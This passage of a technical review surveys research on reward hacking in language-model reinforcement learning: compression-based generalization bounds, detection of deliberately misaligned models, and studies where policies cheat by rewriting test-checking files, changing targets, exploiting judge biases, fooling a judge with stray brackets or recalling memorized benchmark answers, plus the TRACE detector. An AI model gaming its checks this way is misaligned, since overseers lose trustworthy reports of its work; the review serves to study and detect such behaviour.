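Here $A_j$ is the response's reward minus the group average, $h_j$ is its representation in the reward model, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. Training multiplies each response's influence by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and two responses each have a reward half a point above average. The first is 5 units from the average representation, so its $\Delta_j$ is 0.1 and its influence is halved. The second is 20 units away, so its $\Delta_j$ is 0.025 and the factor is −1, which means training makes that response less likely despite its above-average reward.

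This method had the highest win rate in most settings on summaries and general instructions, including against ensembles of reward models. It assumes that wrong decisions are fragile, but if a reward model has learned from thousands of pairs to prefer padding, that mistake may be very robust.

### The stability of finished models

EleutherAI tested a similar idea on models that had finished training. Local volume measures how far the weights can move before a model's behavior changes noticeably. Scherlis and Belrose had found a smaller volume in a deliberately overfitted image network. EleutherAI hoped that misaligned language models would also have smaller volumes, because elaborate strategic behavior might break down after smaller changes to the weights.

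The test used POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The POSER paper had found that random noise in a model's activations distinguished the misaligned models well, and EleutherAI confirmed that their behavior changed more than that of aligned models when the noise was strong. But when EleutherAI randomly changed the weights instead, the misaligned models' behavior changed slightly less on average, and the size of the change was a poor detector whether a larger or a smaller change was treated as the sign of misalignment. Limiting the weight changes to the layer where the activation noise had been added didn't improve detection.

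EleutherAI also computed a local volume for each input to test whether anomalous inputs have small volumes. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Local volume scored 0.380, while a method that detects outliers among the activations scored 0.762. Treating large volumes as suspicious instead would raise the local volume score only to 0.62. A more elaborate version, which compared the distances in a fixed set of directions, scored 0.572.

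These failures don't contradict the results on reward training, because the two studies measure different things. Ackermann and colleagues measured how steeply the proxy reward changes around one policy as it trains. EleutherAI compared separate models and separate inputs using local volume, which depends only on how much the outputs change, not on a reward.

A small change in behavior can have a large effect on the reward. Suppose a policy uses an exploit worth 4 points in 90 percent of its answers, and a disturbance lowers this to 87 percent. The KL divergence is about 0.004 nats, within EleutherAI's tolerance of 0.01, but the average reward falls by 0.12. Another disturbance might reword every answer, which would exceed the tolerance without affecting the reward. There is also no clear reason why a model that has thoroughly learned a bad behavior should be less stable than one that has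 learned a good one.

EleutherAI blames the weights, which compress everything a model has learned into a form that is very hard to interpret. It has stopped working on local volume and now studies how a model's behavior depends on its training data.

### Flat and wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could steer a policy toward a reward maximum that is flat but incorrect. The method would then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They didn't observe this and weren't aware of any reward with such a maximum.

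A policy can probably exploit a reward model's preference for length without reaching a sharp optimum. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every word, and a policy has learned to write 200-word summaries when 50 words would be enough. A small change to the weights might shorten the summaries to 195 words, which lowers the reward by only 0.05 points. Nearly identical summaries always get nearly identical scores, so the proof's lower bound on the proxy's error is zero, even though the reward is badly wrong. In the bracket exploit, by contrast, leaving out a few characters could lower the reward by several points.

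The experiments with reward models were unlikely to reveal this problem. Ackermann and colleagues limited responses to 106 tokens, so a policy had little room to pad its answers. The models that supplied the preferences also did the final judging, so, as in earlier simulations, any bias they had toward longer answers would have counted as true quality.

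## Does a small update guarantee that reward training generalizes?

If an update is small enough relative to the number of training prompts, the updated policy is guaranteed to score nearly as well on new prompts from the same source as on its training prompts. The guarantee concerns only the score, so it also holds for a policy that earns its score by fooling the grader.

Zhu and colleagues formalized the generalization gap for RLVR. In July 2026, they published the first informative bounds of this kind for language models with billions of weights, which they derived by counting the bits in the update.

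### Random text as a fixed function

The argument extends the compression bound, which limits how much better a model with a short description can do in training than on new data. RLVR adds a second source of randomness because the policy samples each token, so its reward on the same prompt varies between attempts. There are far too many possible responses to average over them all.

Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. Suppose the model gives each token $v$ a raw score $\ell_v$. Ordinary sampling at temperature $\tau$ picks a token with probability proportional to $e^{\ell_v/\tau}$. One gets exactly the same probabilities by drawing a random number $\xi_v$ for every token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picking the token with the highest total:

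$$y = \arg\max_v \left(\frac{\ell_v}{\tau} + \xi_v\right)$$

For example, a model with raw scores of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" writes "yes" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. If the noise is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the model writes "yes". A second model with raw scores of 0.5 and 0 gets totals of 0.7 and 0.9 from the same noise, so it writes "no".

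Once the noise for every position in the text has been drawn, the response is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. Neither the prompts nor the noise depend on the update, so we can use a single sample of both to test every possible update.

Let $R(h)$ be the expected reward of update $h$ on new prompts. Let $\hat R(h)$ be its average reward on $m_0$ prompts drawn at random from the $m$ training prompts, with $n$ responses to each. If the reward has range $\Delta$ and the compressed update takes $C$ bits, then except with probability $\delta$,

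$$R(h) \;\ge\; \hat R(h) - \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2m_0}} - \Delta\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2 + 2\log C + \log(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The first penalty accounts for measuring the reward on a sample of the training prompts instead of all of them. The second contains the size of the update. In its factor, the 1 accounts for random variation in which prompts the dataset contains, and the $1/\sqrt n$ accounts for random variation in which responses the policy generated. The small term $2\log C$ is the extra length needed to mark where the description ends.

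Suppose a model is trained on the 456,285 math problems that Zhu and colleagues used, and the update can be encoded in 5,000 bits. If its training accuracy is estimated from 64 responses to each of 4,096 sampled problems, the sampling penalty is 2.2 percentage points and the compression penalty is 7.0. With 95 percent confidence, a policy that solves 60 percent of the sampled training problems will therefore solve at least about 51 percent of new ones.

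The guarantee is this strong because 5,000 bits is only about a hundredth of a bit per problem, too few for the update to have stored many individual answers. At a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, the compression penalty reaches 98 points. An update 14,796 times as large as the first would take 74 million bits. Its penalty would exceed 800 points, which would make the bound vacuous.

### Fitting a policy into a kilobyte

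On average, Zhu and colleagues made their updates 14,796 times more compressible than those of standard LoRA training. They used TinyLoRA, a method that Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*.

Even at its smallest setting, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix $W$, which splits the matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. It keeps the $r$ strongest directions, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and changes only how they combine:

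$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

The $P_i$ are random $r \times r$ matrices that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. All layers can share the same numbers, so training a single number can update the whole network. Anyone with the original model and the random seed can rebuild everything else, so only the $v_i$ count toward the description length.

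Training such a small update directly by reinforcement learning works less well than training a large one first, so Zhu and colleagues use a three-step pipeline they call Progressive RLVR. They first train a teacher, a LoRA adapter of rank 64, with ordinary RLVR. They then distill it into a student with a TinyLoRA adapter. The student generates its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for the whole response. Finally, they quantize the student's adapter by rounding every number in it to one of five values.

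The student's adapter has 16 numbers in each of 249 places in the network, for a total of 3,984. Storing each number as one of five values would take three bits, but a code that gives common values shorter descriptions uses fewer on average. In the programming student, more than 80 percent of the numbers had the same value, close to zero. Listing the five values takes another 80 bits. The researchers tried ten options before choosing five values, and recording that choice takes 4 more bits.

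The bound depends only on the finished update and its reward, not on how anyone found the update, so the teacher's millions of bits do not count toward it. But the guarantee applies only to the student, not the teacher, and the student kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy of standard LoRA training.

### Four domains

Zhu and colleagues applied the pipeline to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The last column of the table is the sum of the two penalties, calculated by putting the size of each update into the formula.

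| Domain | Training prompts | Size of the update | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's. The SQL update was the largest but had the smallest penalty, because its dataset was five times the size of the others.

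The gain of 51 points was also on SQL, where the starting model was right only about 5 percent of the time. The model must put its final query between certain tags, and a correct query outside them gets no credit. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the format.

Both distillation and TinyLoRA were necessary. When Zhu and colleagues trained the TinyLoRA adapter directly with RLVR, without distillation, the bound was 15 points lower on average. When they replaced TinyLoRA with a standard rank-1 LoRA adapter, the bound was vacuous however coarsely they rounded the numbers. Rank-1 LoRA also failed with a smaller model of 2 billion weights, where the guaranteed accuracy was below the model's accuracy before training.

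### What an ordinary test would give

A developer who wants a guarantee could also set aside some problems and test the finished model on them. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this test that has no term for the size of the update. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 responses to each, the penalty is 2.4 points, compared with 10.9 for the math student. Those problems are less than 1 percent of the dataset, and the test works equally well for the teacher.

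Reusing a held-out test to choose between models adds little to the penalty here, although such reuse is the usual argument against relying on held-out tests. If someone trained 1,000 models in advance and picked the one with the best held-out score, the penalty would rise only to 4.0 points. An ordinary test therefore gives a better practical guarantee than the compression bound whenever fresh labeled problems are available. The bound is still useful because it explains why a small update can't overfit much.

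The experiments also gave the students little opportunity to overfit. Each training run had 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 math problems. Most of the problems in the evaluation sample were therefore probably new to the student. Prompt overfitting is a greater risk when developers train many times on a few thousand problems, and the bound is much weaker in that case. For example, with the 7,500 grade-school math problems in GSM8K, a 5,000-bit update has a compression penalty of 54 points.

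The proof also requires that the starting model was built without the training prompts, which may not be true. The math problems come from a collection that was public by 2024, and Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026. If pretraining had stored the answers to many of these problems in the starting model, but the model rarely output them, a tiny update that made it output them would raise its score on the training problems without helping on new ones. The bound wouldn't count the bits that store the answers, because they would already be in the starting model.

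### A guarantee about the score

Even when all its assumptions hold, the bound covers only the reward function used to compute it. Ackermann and colleagues' policy, for example, fooled a language-model judge with stray brackets while getting nearly every problem wrong. Suppose the judge gave such a policy full marks on 95 percent of the training problems and the total penalty was 9 percentage points. The bound would correctly guarantee full marks from the judge on at least 86 percent of new problems, even though nearly all the answers would be wrong.

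The programs that score outputs in RLVR can have the same problem. For programming tasks, the reward is 1 if the code passes the task's unit tests. If those tests are incomplete, code that handles only the tested cases counts as correct, both in training and in the guarantee.

However, the bound can use a different reward from the one used in training. For SQL, Zhu and colleagues trained with a reward of 1, 0 or −1 but calculated the bound for plain accuracy. A developer could train with a cheap grader, then have people or a stricter program grade the responses to the sampled prompts. The bound would then apply to the stricter grade. It would reveal over-optimization, but only because someone had measured the true reward.

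The guarantee also doesn't extend to other kinds of prompts. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on labeled problems from the three domains it hadn't trained on. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the starting model's. Training on mathematics transferred best, with a guaranteed gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. Training on SQL transferred worst to mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the starting model's. A developer can't predict these differences from the number of bits in the update.

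### Thirteen parameters

Updates smaller than those in the table also work. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with rewards for correct answers and a TinyLoRA update of 13 numbers (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent, and with 120 numbers it reached 95 percent. On six math benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, an update of 196 numbers achieved 87 percent of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

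The compression bound is informative for an update this small, even with 7,500 problems. For a 208-bit update, with all the problems evaluated and 64 responses to each, the penalty is 11.6 points. If accuracy on the training problems was also about 91 percent, the bound would guarantee that the model solves at least 79 percent of new problems.

However, part of the improvement on GSM8K may come from format. In the comparison on several benchmarks, which takes the untrained model's figures from other researchers, the same model started at 88.2 percent on GSM8K and reached 91.8 with 13 trained numbers. Differences in how the questions are asked and the answers extracted apparently account for much of the gap between 76 and 88 percent. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 64.6 to 74.6 percent with the same 13 numbers.

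A model that can solve math problems after a 26-byte update probably had the necessary knowledge already. Morris and colleagues suggest that it did and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. In support of this, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had already seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the compression bound can fail.

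An update of 13 numbers can also store far less information than full fine-tuning can. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a model can memorize 3.95 bits of secret sequences per parameter with full fine-tuning. At that rate, 13 numbers would hold about 50 bits, enough for the answers to only a handful of problems.

Fine-tuning on written solutions did much worse at the same size, reaching 83 percent accuracy with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the kind of information each method provides. A written solution contains its author's wording and layout as well as the reasoning, and the model cannot tell which parts matter. A reward shows only whether an answer was right. The model writes new answers in every round, so features unrelated to correctness tend to cancel out.

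With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, the rewards contain at most 90,000 bits, one for each attempt, but training needs far fewer. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained without gradients. They tried out values for the few numbers in a TinyLoRA update, counted how many problems the model solved with each set of values, and used a statistical model of the results to choose the next set.

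Across ten models from four families, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning when there were at most four numbers to set. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it needed about 2,000 attempts at problems to pass the final accuracy that reinforcement learning reached with 101,000. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because Kulkarni and colleagues measured accuracy with the model always choosing its most probable token, and only the search could optimize for that directly. Still, the search found a setting that worked using 2,000 right-or-wrong results, which contain at most 2,000 bits.

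Training without rewards can also work with small updates, though. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can achieve up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that thousands to tens of thousands achieve 95 percent of it. In Progressive RLVR, matching a teacher token by token worked better for a tiny adapter than rewards did. The student in that work trains on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, while the GSM8K comparison used written solutions that the model did not produce. Whether a model trains on its own text may therefore matter more than whether it gets a reward. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on a model's own outputs might give different results.

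### Drawing out or teaching

Researchers call it elicitation when training draws out an ability the model already had, and teaching when training gives it a new one. Test scores don't distinguish the two, because a model may fail at a task before training whether it lacks the ability or just doesn't use it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish them by how much information the model takes in. Their measure builds on prequential coding:

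$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term is the total number of bits needed to encode the $n$ training labels, using the model as it was just before it trained on each label. The second is the number of bits needed to encode $n$ new labels from the same source using the finished model $\theta^*$. The difference, called the excess description length, is the information from training that helps with new examples.

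In the earlier example of prequential coding, 400 labels took 220 bits to encode, and the model's description length was 140 bits. If the final model needs 0.3 bits for each new label, it needs 120 bits for 400 new labels, so the excess description length is 220 − 120 = 100 bits. The other 40 bits of the model's description length are specific to the training labels.

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how elicitation and teaching differ. For teaching, imagine a task made up of $K$ separate facts. Each example involves one fact chosen at random. A label costs $\Delta$ extra bits if the model hasn't met its fact before, and nothing extra afterwards. After $n$ examples, the share of facts the model still lacks is about $e^{-n/K}$. It has met about $K(1-e^{-n/K})$ facts and paid $\Delta$ bits for each. On $n$ new examples, it would still pay $n\Delta e^{-n/K}$ extra bits.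 Subtracting gives

$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \Big(1+\frac{n}{K}\Big)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 facts and $\Delta = 1$ bit, the numbers are as follows:

| Training examples | Excess description length | Per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 179 | 53 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 500 | 96 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0.10 bits |

The first ten examples contribute almost nothing, because a model that has learned ten facts out of 100 still fails on most new examples. The contribution per example then rises, peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact, and falls once most examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

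For elicitation, suppose instead that the model already has eight ways of responding to a kind of question, and assigns each an equal probability of being the one the user wants. If each way gives a different answer to the first question, encoding that question's label takes 3 bits. The label identifies the right way, and the model makes no mistakes after that. The excess description length is 3 bits after one example and still 3 bits after 100, so the excess per example falls from the start.

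Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in experiments with real models. When a model already had the ability, the information per token fell steadily as the dataset grew. When it didn't, the information per token rose at first. After they taught some models multiplication, those models needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn a task that depends on it. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study that uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance.

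The measure also helps predict when an adapter will be too small. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. They have no theory to explain these values.

Nobody can apply the measure directly to reinforcement learning yet because, like any prequential code, it needs a fixed list of labels. The case that RLVR mostly elicits abilities the model already has therefore depends on the size of the updates that work, and it is strong but incomplete. A math-specialized version of Qwen2.5 averaged 37.2 percent on the six benchmarks before training, 43.7 percent with 196 trained parameters and 59.5 percent with full training. The small update achieved less than a third of full training's improvement. The rest may come from new information, or from existing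 knowledge that training 196 parameters can't bring out.

Excess description length could in principle reveal overfitting by becoming negative. Suppose a model memorizes 100 random yes-or-no labels and becomes so overconfident that encoding new labels takes 2 bits each. The training labels required 1 bit each when the model first saw them, so the excess description length is 100 − 200, or −100 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is never negative on average, but their proof assumes that no training step is expected to worsen performance on new data, which rules out overfitting. The calculation also requires held-out labels, so it doesn't detect overfitting that an ordinary test on those labels would miss.

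Reward models do have fixed labels, so one could calculate their excess description length today. But a high value wouldn't mean the reward model had learned to judge quality. If annotators choose the longer of two summaries 70 percent of the time, a reward model that learns to favor length needs an average of 0.12 fewer bits to encode the label of each new pair. This counts as generalizable information because the annotators of the test pairs share the preference.

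## Is exploiting the reward simpler than doing the task?

Exploiting the reward is sometimes simpler than doing the task, but this depends on what "simpler" means. Policies most readily learn exploits that their starting model already produces occasionally, and these aren't always the exploits with the shortest description. The starting model also seems to influence how broadly behavior learned in narrow training generalizes, though researchers disagree about the mechanism.

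### The argument from simplicity

A summarizer has to understand a post to summarize it well, but not to follow the rule "write more". Cases like this suggest a general argument. Many policies earn a high reward on the training prompts, and training favors the simpler ones. If exploiting the reward is simpler than doing the task, training will tend to produce a policy that exploits it.

This argument assumes that the exploit and the intended behavior earn about the same reward. If the exploit earns more, as padding does when a reward model overrates length, optimization favors it even if it is more complicated. The argument also requires "simpler" to mean the same thing when it describes what training favors as when it describes exploits. A behavior can be simple because it takes few bits to describe from scratch, requires only a small change to the pretrained model, or takes little computation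 per answer.

For example, suppose a developer trains a policy on 1,000 fixed problems, each asking for the product of two three-digit numbers. The pretraining data included a website that listed these problems with their answers, so the policy can earn the reward by multiplying or by reciting. Suppose that before this training it multiplies correctly in 1 percent of its attempts and recites the stored answer in 10 percent.

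| Meaning of "simpler" | Multiplying | Reciting | Which is simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to describe from scratch | About 1,000, for a short program | About 20,000, for a table of answers | Multiplying |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 4.6 nats | 2.3 nats | Reciting |
| Computation per answer | About 60 tokens | About 2 tokens | Reciting |

The divergences are the logarithms of 100 and 10 because training has to make the policy always do something it initially does once in 100 or once in 10 attempts. If the website weren't in its pretraining data, the policy would state a correct product without any working only by luck, perhaps once in a million attempts. Reciting would then have a divergence of 13.8 nats, more than multiplying, but it would still take the least computation.

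There is good evidence that reinforcement learning favors small changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or fine-tuning on written answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the policies trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model and kept more of their other abilities.

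The researchers studied the cause in a small network that had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many policies could score perfectly. Reinforcement learning found one close to the starting network, while fine-tuning moved the network toward whichever labels the researchers chose. When they chose the labels that required the smallest change, fine-tuning disturbed the network's other abilities even less than reinforcement learning did.

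This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already writes. An exploit also earns the reward, which suggests that a policy will find the exploit first if the starting model produces it more often than honest solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues compared different ways of doing a task correctly, so their experiments didn't test this.

### From simple policies to better ones

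The LLC is closer to a description length. It measures how quickly the region of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends its theory from prediction to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with the regret $G$, which is the best possible average reward minus the policy's average reward.

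To compare policies, they estimate the regret of weights $w$ from $n$ recorded episodes, which earlier versions of the policy may have produced:

$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1 g_1 + \rho_2 g_2 + \dots + \rho_n g_n}{n}$$

Here $g_i$ is the regret of episode $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the episode's probability under $w$ divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. An episode that is twice as likely under $w$ counts double. The theory then gives each set of weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nG_n(w)}$. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, the weights near a solution have a high total probability if

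$$n\,G_n + \lambda \log n$$

is low, where $\lambda$ is the solution's LLC. This is the same trade-off as in ordinary training, with regret in place of loss. If one policy has a regret that is higher by $\delta G$ and an LLC that is lower by $\delta\lambda$, the simpler policy is more probable until the number of episodes reaches $n^*$, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

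For example, if the LLCs differ by 200 and the regrets by 0.02, the policy with lower regret takes over after about 117,000 episodes. If the regrets differ by only 0.002, it takes over after about 1.4 million. The theory therefore predicts that training will stay at one policy for a while, then switch abruptly to another with lower regret and a higher LLC.

The test used a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40 percent of the training episodes and in a random cell in the others. The mouse earned more reward for reaching the cheese in fewer steps. The averages in the table come from 25 networks trained from different random seeds.

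| Stage | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, going through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

At each switch, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as predicted. The middle stage did not appear in some settings. The results also show how a simple policy can look like the intended one. A mouse in the second stage reaches the cheese whenever the cheese is in the corner, so a developer who tested only those episodes would think the mouse had learned to look for cheese.

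In this experiment, more training solves the problem because the reward is correct. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same preference for simplicity contributes to reward hacking in RLHF, since "longer responses are better" is a simpler pattern than real quality. However, the regret in their formula is measured against the training reward. If that reward overrates padding, a policy that pads has lower regret than one that doesn't, and more episodes make the padding policy more probable.

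The formula therefore implies that a simple exploit earning slightly less reward than doing the task should appear early and then disappear, whereas an exploit that is more complicated than the task but earns more should appear late and stay. The second pattern resembles over-optimization, in which the true reward first rises and then falls. Elliott and colleagues didn't test this, because their reward had no error to exploit.

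It is also unclear how well the theory describes actual training. Nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the policies that the formula favors, and the theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting position. During the third stage, the LLC gradually fell although the mouse's behavior hardly changed. The LLC therefore depends partly on how the network represents a policy, not only on how complicated the behavior is.

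### Exploits that need a head start

If a short description were enough for a policy to learn an exploit, a policy that can edit its own tests should nearly always learn to edit them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It writes its solution in one file and can also rewrite a second file that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

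A model can cheat by making the check always return "true", which takes one line of code. But when Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 percent, passed only because o4-mini had cheated. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated at first, but reinforcement learning brought the behavior back. Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model almost never cheated and solved about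 78 percent of problems.

The exploit was equally short with and without the fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning presumably changed how often the policy tried it. If a policy cheats once in 100 attempts, about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts contain a cheat that training can reinforce. If it cheats once in 100,000 attempts, fewer than 0.01 percent of groups do.

The form of the cheating supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been given o4-mini's examples, almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat on its own, never did this, and instead wrote an expression it could calculate and changed the target to match. This exploit is more roundabout but probably closer to what the model was already doing.

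Even after the same fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, and some smaller models cheated on less than 20 percent of problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models 2,000 examples each and varied the share that were cheats. When 5 percent of the examples were cheats, Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19 percent of the time, and at 10 or 20 percent it cheated roughly half the time. Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time at all three shares, but took longer to reach that rate when fewer of the examples were cheats.

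### When a policy finds an exploit

A language model that judges answers can be exploited in many ways, and the simplicity of an exploit doesn't determine how soon a policy finds it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a judge one bias at a time. The judge added half a point whenever an answer contained a certain feature, such as specific words, self-praise, or a fixed layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on this score and recorded when the feature came to dominate the policy's answers.

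The policy began to exploit the bonus for specific words after 116 steps when it trained on general instructions, but only after 460 steps when it trained on health questions. What differed was how the words related to good answers. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers compared the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers with its odds in unsuccessful ones:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

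Here $p$ is the share of successful answers that have the feature, and $q$ is the share of unsuccessful answers that do. If the feature appears in half of the successful answers and a third of the unsuccessful ones, the ratio is 2. For the specific words, the ratio was 1.09 on general instructions and 0.57 on health questions. Within each dataset, the policy found biases sooner when their ratio was higher. This is probably because training reinforces a feature along with the successful answers it appears in, so the policy uses it more often even before the bonus has much effect.

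Exploits that were easier to produce did seem to spread faster once the policy had found them. The fixed layout spread more slowly than the other features. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time. These patterns are based on only six runs with hacking. In two other runs, the policy never found the planted bias.

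An exploit also becomes relatively easier when the task itself gets harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models word and sliding-block puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on. As the puzzles got harder and the ways to cheat stayed the same, most models cheated more often.

But relative simplicity isn't the only possible reason. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems with language models as judges. The policy learned exploits only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. A successful exploit on these problems received about 2.6 times as much weight in training as one on easy problems, which the policy had originally solved five to seven times in eight. Honest answers already earn the reward on easy problems, so an exploit gains little over them, however simple it is.

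### Rewards that bring back memorized answers

In the multiplication example, reciting the answers was the smaller change because the model had already memorized them during pretraining. Something similar appears to have happened with Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models specialized in mathematics. Researchers found that its benchmark scores rose substantially even when the reward was random, depended only on format, or favored wrong answers, none of which can teach a model how to solve the problems.

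In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training made the 7-billion-weight version recall answers it had seen in pretraining. Given only the beginning of a MATH-500 question, the model could often complete the question and its answer. As training with incorrect rewards went on, it assigned higher probability to the benchmark's answers but lower probability to the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the benchmark, assigned lower probability to the answers as well.

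Yan and colleagues then looked for where in the network the recall begins. They took problems the model had got wrong before training but right after it, and restored the original weights in parts of three middle layers. Accuracy on these problems fell from 98 to 86 percent, but it hardly changed on problems the model had solved both before and after training. The model from before this training got 78 percent of the chosen problems right in the same test, so the effect is less dramatic than it looks, and many of the earlier failures may have been bad luck or poor formatting.

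A more selective test also gave evidence of recall. Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognize memorized problems from the model's internal activity, and weakened the relevant units only when the detector fired. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that the model is unlikely to have seen, the detector never fired. Scores there had still risen slightly after training, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Part of the general improvement therefore probably came from better formatting.

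A table of benchmark answers is long and complicated to describe from scratch, but this starting model needs very little new information to use it. Donoway and colleagues would call this elicitation rather than teaching.

### How early the reward becomes available

An exploit that takes little computation should also make most of the written reasoning unnecessary. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this to detect exploits that a model's reasoning doesn't mention. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average proxy reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

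$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R \mid \text{first share } s \text{ of the reasoning}\big]\, ds$$

Suppose a policy that copies a leaked answer earns an average reward of 0.9 no matter where its reasoning is cut off, so its score is 0.9. An honest policy might earn 0.1 until it has written 80 percent of its reasoning and 0.9 after that, for a score of 0.26. The method treats a response as a likely exploit if its score is above the starting model's average, so it needs no examples of cheating.

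The researchers planted exploits in math problems, for instance by hiding the answer in a problem's identification number or by accepting any negative number as correct. As a 3-billion-weight policy learned to use the hidden answers, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a policy trained without them stayed low. TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-weight language model that read the reasoning. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE had an F1 score of about 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for a 32-billion-weight model that read the reasoning.

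KL divergence and reasoning length changed in much the same way in the honest and cheating policies, so neither helped detect the cheating. This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning favors small changes. Training may find the smallest change that earns the reward, but the size of that change doesn't show whether the policy earned it honestly.

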